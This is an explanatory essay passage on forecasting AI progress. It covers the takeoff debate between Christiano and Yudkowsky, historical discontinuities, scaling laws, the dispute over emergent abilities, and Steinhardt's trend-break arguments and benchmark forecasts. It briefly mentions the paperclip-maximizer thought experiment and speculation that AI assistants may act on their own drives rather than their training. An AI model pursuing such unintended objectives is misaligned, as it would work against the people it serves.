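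Several of the jumps give some support to Christiano, because they suggest that large jumps may come more easily in one feature than in overall value. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired a shell about 25 miles into the air, when the previous record Grace knew of was around one mile. But it was inaccurate and carried a small payload, and the German army seems to have wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians. Perhaps engineers could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. The first transatlantic telegraph was a huge advance for short messages, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Even nuclear weapons were not clearly more cost-effective than ordinary explosives at first, though the evidence on that is weak.

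The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is more helpful to Yudkowsky. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When Alcock and Brown did so, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Two fairly smooth trends, in aeroplane speed and range, produced a jump in the speed of ocean crossings. AI progress could jump in the same way if AI had to reach some level of reliability before it could carry out research without people.

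Writing about intercontinental missiles, Grace points out that someone who watched the right trends could have predicted a jump of this kind. Predicting one in AI is difficult because nobody knows where the threshold is.

The AI Impacts study gives several base rates for large, robust jumps. About 32% of the trends had at least one, but on average a trend had only 0.001 a year, which is about a 1% chance in a decade. These jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress. Each figure is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might contain jumps.

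The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by choosing technologies without regard to whether they had jumped, and got a rate of 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. Nuclear weapons depended on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable ahead in AI. Researchers had worked on AI for 60 years and had probably found the easy gains. A jump close to human level is also a more specific prediction than a jump at some point. These are sensible reasons, but they show that applying the historical record to AI still requires judgements about AI itself.

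Besides AlexNet, the study's only completed AI case was chess, where ratings from 1984 to 2018 showed no jump of more than ten years' progress. The study had no completed case on Go, the AI example that the two men disputed most. AI Impacts still regards a jump in AI as an open question, because many people who have thought about it disagree.

A historian of engineering might conclude from the study that jumps are rare, but might not if they looked mainly at aeroplanes and telegraphs.

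### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky to make predictions in advance if he was going to claim afterwards that events had proved him right. This was difficult because, as Astral Codex Ten puts it, Christiano expected steady growth and Yudkowsky expected steady growth until everyone suddenly died, and the two forecasts look the same until the end.

The debate moved some readers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense fell by about four points, to 69%. In an informal survey, the median answer went from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (complete agreement with Christiano) to 9 (complete agreement with Yudkowsky).

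The two men eventually found a question about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Astral Codex Ten describes the deadline as "before 2025", but the forecasts included the 2025 contest, and this decided the outcome.

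In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems within the time limits. Neither model solved the sixth, which was the hardest. Both scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, while OpenAI relied on former medallists.

Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore the better one on gold. Bayes' rule shows how much credit that earns him:

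new odds = old odds × (probability he gave the result / probability Christiano gave it)

The ratio is 0.16 / 0.08, or 2, so the result should double a reader's odds that Yudkowsky had the better picture. A reader who began at 50% should move to 67%, and one who began at 10% should move to about 18%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91, and the reader at 50% would have dropped only to 48%. Going from 10% to 90% means multiplying the odds by 81, which would take about seven independent results as favourable as this one.

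Both men gave limits instead of exact numbers, so the true ratio could be higher. If Christiano meant 5% and Yudkowsky 25%, the ratio would be 5, and the reader who started at 50% should move to 83%.

But this calculation compares two forecasters, and the Olympiad is only loosely connected to takeoff. Someone who expected smooth but faster progress could also have thought gold quite likely by 2025. The approach to gold was not especially abrupt. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some problems. Christiano seems to have been wrong about the speed of progress, as Gleave had been when he thought deep learning was slowing down.

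How much a gold should change a reader's view of takeoff depends on how probable it was under each view, regardless of who holds that view. If gold by 2025 had a 12% chance given a sudden takeoff and a 10% chance given a gradual one, the ratio would be 1.2. A reader who started at 50% for a sudden takeoff would then move to about 55%, and one who started at Christiano's one in three would move to 37.5%.

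## Smooth loss and uneven skills in language models

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in 2021, machine-learning researchers already had a curve far smoother than any leaderboard. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and plotted their loss, the average penalty for predicting the next piece of text badly. They thanked Christiano, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts.

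For models with plenty of training text, the results lay close to one formula:

loss = (constant / parameters)^0.076

Increasing the parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a drop of about 16%. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes a model roughly 10,000 times larger. With the constant that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, a model of 1.5 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.30, so it typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of about 10%. For a model ten times larger, the formula gives a loss of 1.93, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%.

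Similar formulas held for the amount of text and computing power, and some of the trends covered more than seven orders of magnitude. The design of the network had little effect. For example, a wide network with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. Researchers could predict the outcome of a long training run from its early part.

Someone who sees these plots every day has good reason to expect the next model's loss to follow the same trend. But the plots don't show which predictions improved or whether the model can do anything new.

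Kaplan and colleagues said they had no solid theory of why the formulas worked. They also calculated that the formulas would contradict one another at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, so the trends had to break down by that scale.

### What later work corrected

The first large correction concerned how to divide extra computing power between model size and training text. Given ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model about 5.4 times larger and used about 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported more than 400 training runs and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. The paper tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla was trained with the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters,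 but on four times as much text, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the error mainly to the use of small models and to not counting embedding parameters, which turn fragments of text into numbers. According to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan and colleagues also left out the computation in the network's last layer, so they understated the total by roughly 10% for larger models and 90% for the smallest. They also used the same warm-up period, during which a model learns at a reduced rate, for models of every size, and it was too long for the small ones.

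*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partially reconstructs the data behind the Chinchilla results and questions their published confidence intervals. But the newer Chinchilla formula still seems to predict loss better than Kaplan's outside the range of data used to fit it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted both formulas to models with one ratio of text to parameters, then used them to predict the loss at other ratios. Kaplan's formula explained about 50% of the variation and Chinchilla's about 78%.

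The corrections left the curve just as smooth, so a student who learned either formula would still expect loss to fall steadily. But they show that a line can fit very well and still lead to expensive mistakes, since several companies had built models that were too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

### A curve from physicists

Several of the people who fitted the 2020 curve had trained in physics. Kaplan was a theoretical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, McCandlish and Tom Henighan also had doctorates in physics, and Dario Amodei had one in biophysics. Others, such as Alec Radford, came from machine learning. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules, and hoped someone would find the underlying "statistical mechanics".

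This makes it harder to attribute the field's smoothest curve to habits that people pick up from leaderboards. Physicists learn to look for simple relations between a few large-scale quantities, and may well try a power law first. But they weren't the first to find the pattern, and they cited earlier work, including *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues. People from both physics and machine learning could find the pattern because it was in the data.

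Physical systems can also change abruptly. Water that heats steadily stays liquid until it boils. In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson described how large systems can behave in ways that their parts don't suggest. Kaplan and colleagues quoted his title as a warning that smooth improvement in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth doesn't reveal which technologies are behind it.

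### Ten steps in a row

Part of the reason is that any one skill affects very few predictions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the weather, where daily conditions vary much more than seasonal averages.

The scoring method can also turn a gradual improvement into an abrupt one. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the final answer is right only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a right answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

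| Accuracy per step | Chance that all ten steps are right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 per step raises the final score by about 11 points, while going from 0.80 to 0.95, half as large an improvement, raises it by 49. A small test makes the change look even more abrupt. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving each problem would most likely solve none out of 100, and a researcher might conclude that it couldn't do the task at all.

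### Skills that appeared with size

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took three examples from published results. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. Accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, versions of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing would score 25%. The full model scored 60%. In the third example, a Google model that wrote computer programs improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when its size doubled.

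GPT-3 had about 117 times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2020 study. Kaplan's formula gives a loss about 30% lower for a model of that size, but nobody could have predicted from this figure that the model would learn to add.

The addition results look less strange when roughly converted to per-digit accuracy. If each sum needed three correct digits and mistakes were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. That is still a large improvement, but the last two models differ thirteenfold in size, and a few models in between might have shown a more gradual rise.

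Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both papers. They had probably studied loss curves as much as anyone, and they still warned that particular skills could appear unexpectedly. They thought predictable loss would encourage companies to invest in larger models, while unpredictable skills would make the consequences hard to foresee.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered many more cases. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not predict it. Their main examples were eight tests that used few-shot prompting, in which the model sees a few solved examples before it answers a new one. The tests covered five families of models, and performance on each test stayed near chance until the models reached a certain size,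 then rose well above chance.

One of the eight was Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands what a word means in a given sentence. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or its training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation, scored above chance without the major redesign they had suggested. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier scores would have expected PaLM to do no better than guessing.

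Skills also depended on factors other than size. A smaller version of PaLM, with 62 billion parameters, scored above chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, another Google model, and GPT-3 scored close to chance, although both were more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. The size at which a skill appears therefore depends on how the model is built, and later researchers may get the same skill from a smaller model.

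Wei and colleagues also noted that giving credit only for exact answers can disguise steady improvement as emergence. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers was already falling while the usual scores were still near chance. But they thought the scoring explained only part of the pattern, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose an option, and the loss didn't help them predict when the scores would rise.

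### The argument that many jumps are a mirage

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested this suspicion in three ways in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They first asked four sizes of GPT-3 to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on the longer problems showed the familiar jump. When they instead counted the wrong fragments in the same answers, performance improved steadily with size. With more test problems, they also found that even the small models did better than chance.

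"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Emergence appeared under at most five of the collection's 39 preferred scoring methods. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, two methods accounted for more than 92% of the cases. One gives credit only if the answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

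The second method can produce a jump from a single question. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60. Their marks are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which squares the distance between the probability and 1, falls from 0.36 to 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16, with no jump in the middle. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, its apparent jumps disappeared.

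In the last test, the researchers produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, and the larger ones did steadily better. When the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole set of digits right, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly as size increased.

This is strong evidence about arithmetic, because the researchers changed only the scoring. The 92% is harder to interpret, since it would be less striking if most BIG-Bench tests used those two scoring methods anyway. The explanation for multiple-choice tests is also incomplete. Models should start to get different questions right at different sizes, so the average score on a whole test would jump only if they started to get many questions right at about the same size. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that language models might still have emergent abilities, and they could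 not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla to check.

Some of the publicity was less careful. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. *Why Science Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, a column published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited the result to support the claim in its title. But Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight applies too, since Schaeffer and colleagues chose their measures after the models existed.

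### Replies

Many people care whether the whole answer is right. If a model adds 250 and 130 and gets 390, two of its three digits are right but the answer is useless. Niroula credits Wei with the point that arithmetic has to be exact, and adds that most interesting problems depend on the error rate in this uneven way. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei also stressed that developers train a model only to predict the next word and don't specify which abilities it should acquire.

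Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted skills against loss instead of model size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. Models with the same loss did about equally well on various tasks, even if they differed in size and in how much text they were trained on, provided the rest of the setup was the same. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain value and then rose, even with continuous scoring. If they are right, a skill can jump while loss falls smoothly, and researchers who have only seen models with loss above the threshold can't find that threshold by extending the skill curve.

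Chance may also determine when a model acquires a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models of different sizes, repeating each size with the same data and settings but different random starting values. Performance improved steadily with size in some series of models and jumped in others. The results fell into clusters, even on continuous measures, as if each model had either learned the key concept or missed it. Suppose 10% of small models learn a concept, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones. The average over many runs rises smoothly, but a company that can afford only one run at the largest size sees only whether that model learned the concept. The experiments used small models and larger ones that were only partly retrained, because training many large models from scratch would cost too much.

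*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary. The models were small, so the finding may not carry over to commercial ones.

A sudden change in skill can still be predictable. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) describes giving small models extra training on a task, which makes the skill appear earlier. The researchers measured how much earlier it appeared with different amounts of extra training, then extrapolated to almost no extra training to estimate when an ordinary model would acquire the skill.

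### Predicting skills from loss in 2025 and 2026

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier team's results on 46 tasks and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, followed no trend, or was too noisy to predict.

Small differences in experimental setup could change whether a trend appeared. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one team's scores went up and down while another's improved smoothly, although their methods differed only in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but models with a wider range of losses did show one. The 39% figure is therefore specific to one collection of models and tasks.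 Lourie and colleagues added that better methods might make such predictions more reliable.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. At Apple, they studied models of up to 17 billion parameters, keeping the ratio of text to parameters fixed. On several popular tests, the logarithm of accuracy followed a simple power law in the training budget. Predicting accuracy directly from the budget also worked better than predicting the loss first and then accuracy from the loss, because errors from the two stages add up.

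In the ten-step problem, taking the logarithm turns a product of ten accuracies into a sum of ten terms. If the loss on each step follows a power law, the negative logarithm of the final accuracy does too, and the sudden rise becomes a straight line on log-log axes. Someone who knew this could have forecast the rise from small models, as long as those models' scores were high enough to measure.

Researchers can also use machine learning to forecast a model's skills. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that learned from the training histories of published models. On 66 tasks, its predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula. It also worked on families of models it hadn't seen. But it bases its predictions on a model's past scores, which may contain little useful information if the model is still performing at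 chance. A low average error can also hide a few large misses, which would matter to anyone worried about sudden jumps in skill.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should count as emergent if scores jump on a pass-or-fail test but rise steadily on a finer one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends more demanding checks for claims of emergence, which are stronger if the jump persists when the scoring and the prompt change, appears within groups of easy and hard questions, and comes with a change in how the model works internally.

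### Which plot to trust

People on both sides could cite the same models. Wei saw a jump in GPT-3's arithmetic because he plotted the share of correct answers, and Schaeffer saw steady progress because he plotted the number of mistakes. Both worked in machine learning, which may explain why they both answered with a graph, but not why they disagreed.

Readers didn't divide into clear camps over the results either. In a post on the forum LessWrong named after Wei's paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a writer who had previously argued against a sudden takeoff called the paper strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps. In another discussion there, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a commenter drew almost the opposite lesson from GPT-3. The commenter thought GPT-3 mattered because the trend lines had continued when most people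 expected them to stop, but also warned that progress is a stack of S-shaped curves and ends if the next one doesn't arrive.

A jump in one skill as models grow does not by itself make AI progress discontinuous. The horizontal axis shows model size, so the speed of the change in calendar time depends on how quickly companies build larger models. Most of the skills in these papers were also too narrow to matter much alone.

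The ability to do AI research might improve less smoothly, because a research project involves many steps. If a project has 100 steps that all have to be right, an accuracy of 95% per step gives success 0.6% of the time, 99% gives 37%, and 99.9% gives 90%. Small gains in accuracy per step would therefore take AI from almost never finishing a project to usually finishing it. In real projects, people and AI systems can notice mistakes and go back to fix them, which would spread the change over a longer period.

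Loss plots could still lead researchers to expect smooth progress, especially those who see the plots every day and seldom test particular skills. Comparing these researchers with people who build skill tests would be a better way to check this than comparing machine learning with other fields. But Kaplan and his colleagues knew the smooth curve best, and they didn't assume that skills would follow it.

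## Jacob Steinhardt's criticism of trend extrapolation

If skills don't reliably follow the loss curve, researchers need another way to forecast them. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Christiano and others, addressed this problem in a January 2022 series of blog posts, *More Is Different for AI*. He took the title from the Philip Anderson essay that Kaplan and colleagues had also quoted.

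Steinhardt described two approaches to the risks of future AI. People who take the Engineering approach start from existing systems. They look for problems that already matter or are likely to grow, and they predict the future by extending measurable trends. People who take the Philosophy approach start from the limit of very advanced systems and reason with thought experiments, such as Bostrom's, in which an AI asked to make paperclips turns the whole planet into paperclip factories.

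Engineers and philosophers both worry that AI systems may pursue the wrong objectives, but for different reasons. Engineers point to cases like Facebook's recommender system, while philosophers rely on arguments like those in *Superintelligence* and are more confident that the problem is serious. They disagree more about self-driving cars that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Philosophers tend to expect more data to fix this, and worry instead about situations where people couldn't supply the right answers even in principle.

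Steinhardt wrote that most machine-learning researchers favour Engineering and that the median researcher has roughly no sympathy for Philosophy. He began mostly on the Engineering side himself, and said he was still inclined to forecast by asking what would happen if existing trends continued. He offered no survey of his colleagues and didn't say that their training had made them favour Engineering.

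### Four breaks in the trend

Steinhardt argued in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* that predicting the future purely by extrapolating trends is self-defeating. Larger scale, he wrote, had repeatedly brought new kinds of behaviour that earlier trends didn't suggest, and such changes were becoming more frequent. Someone who extends trends consistently should extend that one too, and so expect other trends to break.

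The first came around 1995, when cheap storage made it practical for computers to learn from large collections of examples. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Warren Weaver had suggested statistical translation in 1949, but IBM didn't publish its first such model, which learned from 2.87 million sentences, until 1988.

The second came around 2015, when researchers had enough computing power and data to train very deep networks. Simpler methods tend to beat deep learning when both are scarce, but deep learning does far better when both are plentiful. Translation researchers had spent years on hand-designed systems that translated phrase by phrase, and neural networks made most of that work unnecessary.

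The third was few-shot learning in 2020. GPT-3 could translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had trained it specifically for this. Between versions of GPT-3 with 100 million and 400 million parameters, translation scores rose from 5 to 25 on BLEU, a metric based on the runs of words a translation shares with human ones. Some of the abruptness may come from this scoring method, as Schaeffer and colleagues later argued about other skills.

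The fourth was grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues identified in 2021. A network that groks first memorises its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. On some artificial logic and mathematics problems, networks got every training example right after 1,000 steps of training but almost no new ones. Their accuracy on new examples suddenly began to rise after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by 1 million. A researcher who stopped at 50,000 steps would probably have concluded that the network couldn't learn the rule.

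The gaps between these dates are 20 years, five years and one year. Steinhardt warned that his list was probably affected by selection bias and weighted towards recent events. He still expected a more careful list to support the same conclusion, and he offered to bet on further transitions.

His warning matters because the four examples differ greatly in size. Cheap storage changed how most of the field worked, while grokking appeared in small artificial problems. By 2022, people might well have forgotten a 1995 result as small as grokking. The breaks would then seem to be getting more frequent even if they weren't.

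The examples also differ in how sudden they were. Steinhardt used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from greater scale, and reserved "phase transition" for sharp ones. Yet he called all four examples phase transitions, including the change in storage, which took more than a decade. Even the suddenness of grokking depends on the axis, since the rise between 100,000 and 1 million steps looks steep on a logarithmic scale but could take up as much as nine-tenths of the run on a linear one.

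Later in the series, Steinhardt criticised early thought experiments for imagining one AI far more powerful than any other technology of its time. He did not predict a sudden takeoff and expected many systems with a continuous distribution of capabilities, much as Hanson and Shah did. A person can therefore distrust trend lines and still expect continuous progress, because new kinds of behaviour may appear even if the best system is never far ahead of the next best.

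### An objection about the evidence

One reader objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for sudden changes came from the Engineering side. The reader wrote that Steinhardt had at most shown that such changes are hard to predict, and asked for any evidence that the Philosophy approach predicted them better.

Steinhardt replied that he considered neither approach inferior. He recommended a roughly even split, which could vary with a person's temperament. He put himself at 70% empiricism and 30% philosophy because he loves data, and thought the reverse would also be reasonable. In his reply, he gave no example of philosophers making the better prediction.

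Steinhardt's case complicates the view that machine-learning training leads people to expect smooth AI progress. He knew about few-shot learning and grokking because he worked in machine learning. People trained in the field see hundreds of smooth curves, but they also see exceptions like these, so their training can give them both the expectation of smooth progress and evidence against it.

A defender of the training explanation could answer that Steinhardt is unusual, as he says himself. Most of his colleagues had access to the same results but, by his account, kept extrapolating. He also knew Christiano and published on forums where people took thought experiments seriously. His research may have given him the examples, and his contact with the earlier entrants' arguments may have made him more willing to generalize from them.

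### Three anchors

A week after his post on the four transitions, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), Steinhardt proposed a way to forecast when trends may break. He suggested comparing future AI with several "anchors", things it might resemble. Current systems are the obvious anchor, but they give no warning of skills that don't exist yet. Humans are a second anchor. People can plan over months and learn a subject from one textbook, so sufficiently advanced AI presumably will too, but the comparison doesn't show when, and it can make AI seem more human than it is.

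His third anchor was the thought experiment, especially imagining what an AI would do if it were a perfect optimizer. Optimizing a system to produce likely text does not specifically optimize it to be truthful, so someone reasoning this way would correctly predict that language models repeat common falsehoods. But Steinhardt made this point after researchers had observed the behaviour, so it is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been.

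Steinhardt also used a thought experiment to argue that AI behaviour could change suddenly. Training alters a network slowly, but a model can learn very quickly from the text in front of it. If AI assistants work for long periods and learn mostly from that text, their behaviour may come to depend less on their training and more on whatever drives they happen to have. Extrapolating a benchmark curve wouldn't suggest this possibility, because the argument depends on the difference between the two kinds of learning.

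In *Anchor weights for ML* (2022), Steinhardt gave current systems a weight of 4, complex systems (a class that includes brains, organisations and ecosystems) 3, and thought experiments 2. He gave humans only 0.3, partly because they are a single example. He thought many people implicitly favoured either current systems or thought experiments over the other by five to one, and that this was a mistake.

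One reader found it hard to choose weights without a specific question, since future AI will probably resemble humans in some ways and not in others. Steinhardt agreed that concrete questions were better, but thought the numbers would reveal hidden disagreements. The numbers are useful for that, but he didn't derive them from any record of successful forecasts.

### Findings that outlast the breaks

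Steinhardt's biggest disagreement with the Philosophy approach was over how much researchers can learn from experiments on current systems. He thought the findings from such experiments often hold for very different later systems, even after new skills emerge.

One case he cited was adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a network give a wrong answer. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Networks had changed a great deal by 2022, but as far as he knew, they all still had this weakness, and the best partial remedy was still to train on such inputs.

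In another case, researchers had noticed by about 2016 that networks need fewer labelled examples for a new task if they have first trained on a large amount of other data. Taken to its extreme, this finding implies that a network with enough earlier training could learn a task from a handful of examples, which is called few-shot learning.

So the series presents few-shot learning as both a break in one trend and the continuation of another. GPT-3 would have surprised someone who plotted translation scores for small models, but someone who plotted the number of examples needed for a new task might have seen it coming. Steinhardt's position is consistent, because he says people have to think about which generalization is right, and he admits that the explanation for a lasting trend is often obvious only in hindsight. But this makes his advice hard to follow in advance, for the reason Yudkowsky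 gave, which is that people learn what to graph too late.

Steinhardt also cited the phage group, biologists who studied viruses that infect bacteria when most of their colleagues studied more complex organisms. Many of their findings turned out to apply to humans, though some biologists had doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. One reader replied that the biologists already knew a lot about humans and so knew what to look for. An alien who had only seen bacteria might conclude that intelligent beings on Earth reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers may be closer to the alien's position, since nobody has seen the systems they want to predict.

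### The 2021 forecasting contest

Steinhardt had already started testing how well people forecast AI progress. In August 2021 his research group commissioned forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters gave probabilities for the best score on each of four benchmarks in June of every year from 2022 to 2025.

Berkeley researchers had compiled one benchmark, MATH, from 12,500 high-school competition problems. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 240*, Clark (2021) introduced it as an area "where just scaling things up doesn't help". The best score was 6.9%, and at least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do.

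Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes to the images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. If those ranges had been accurate and the four questions independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. The result on altered images was lower than expected, so the forecasters didn't underestimate progress on every question.

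MATH was by far the largest miss. The forecasters had expected 52% by June 2025, and even that had surprised Steinhardt, who wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. Google's model Minerva came close to 52% three years early, but Google released the result on the day the forecasts closed. If Google had released it a day later, the best score at closing would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic.

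Low pay doesn't fully explain the miss, though the average reward was only about $20 per question. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and it gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by 2026. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, but Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought the MATH result would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

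It isn't clear that the forecasters extrapolated too cautiously, because they had almost no trend to extrapolate. One commenter recalled that MATH scores had been published for only two models when the contest began, and suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other new benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Someone who knew that history could have expected a large early gain on MATH without thought experiments.

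Minerva's score also came from several improvements at once. Google trained it on more mathematical text, had it write out its reasoning, and used voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts. Voting can pick the right answer even when most attempts are wrong. For example, if 30 of 100 attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer appears more than ten times, the right answer wins. Voting added almost 17 points to Minerva's score, while making the model 8.7 times larger added about 7.

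Google combined several gains before it published, so the graph shows one large step. Greenblatt described nearly the reverse on ImageNet, where researchers published soon after they passed the record.

### The second year

Steinhardt suspected in 2022 that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than the Hypermind forecasters. To test his own judgement, he spent an hour with his research group making new predictions, which he explained in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022).

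The best MATH score had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and at that pace it would reach 85.1% by June 2023. But scores on earlier benchmarks had often jumped at first and then risen more slowly, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the old pace, which gave 71%. He got roughly the same figure by listing improvements that researchers might still make to Minerva. He then raised his forecast to 73%, partly because he had underestimated progress before and partly because forecasters on Metaculus expected a slightly higher score.

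| Forecast for June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Recent pace continues unchanged | 85.1% | 89% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt did well on both questions, mostly by extrapolating. He used what he knew about benchmarks to decide how much he expected the trend to slow. A forecast that assumed an unchanged pace would have been close on MMLU but far too high on MATH, so the forecasters' errors in the first year don't mean that people should simply predict faster progress.

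In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt checked the reasoning behind his forecasts as well as the numbers. He had identified most of the sources of improvement but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He counted the exercise as only two data points.

He also changed his mind about experts. In a 2022 tournament organised by Ezra Karger and colleagues, AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with strong records) predicted MATH and MMLU scores for 2024. The superforecasters first gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55%, a threshold barely above Minerva's score. They later raised their forecasts, but Steinhardt still judged the experts' predictions better when he compared both with the Metaculus forecasts of August 2023.

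If machine-learning training made people expect progress to be too gradual, the experts should have made worse forecasts than the generalists. Their forecasts seem to have been somewhat better, though perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time. Steinhardt suggested that his earlier, lower opinion of experts came from informal hallway conversations, and that people think harder when they have to write down a number. Researchers' apparent expectation of smooth progress could therefore come partly from how casually people ask them.

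### After 2023

MATH scores soon far exceeded the original forecasts. Within weeks of the 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer programs reached 84.3%, though the contest didn't allow such tools. By early 2025, leading models scored about 97% on MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems. The 2021 forecasters had expected 52% by June 2025, though on the full set.

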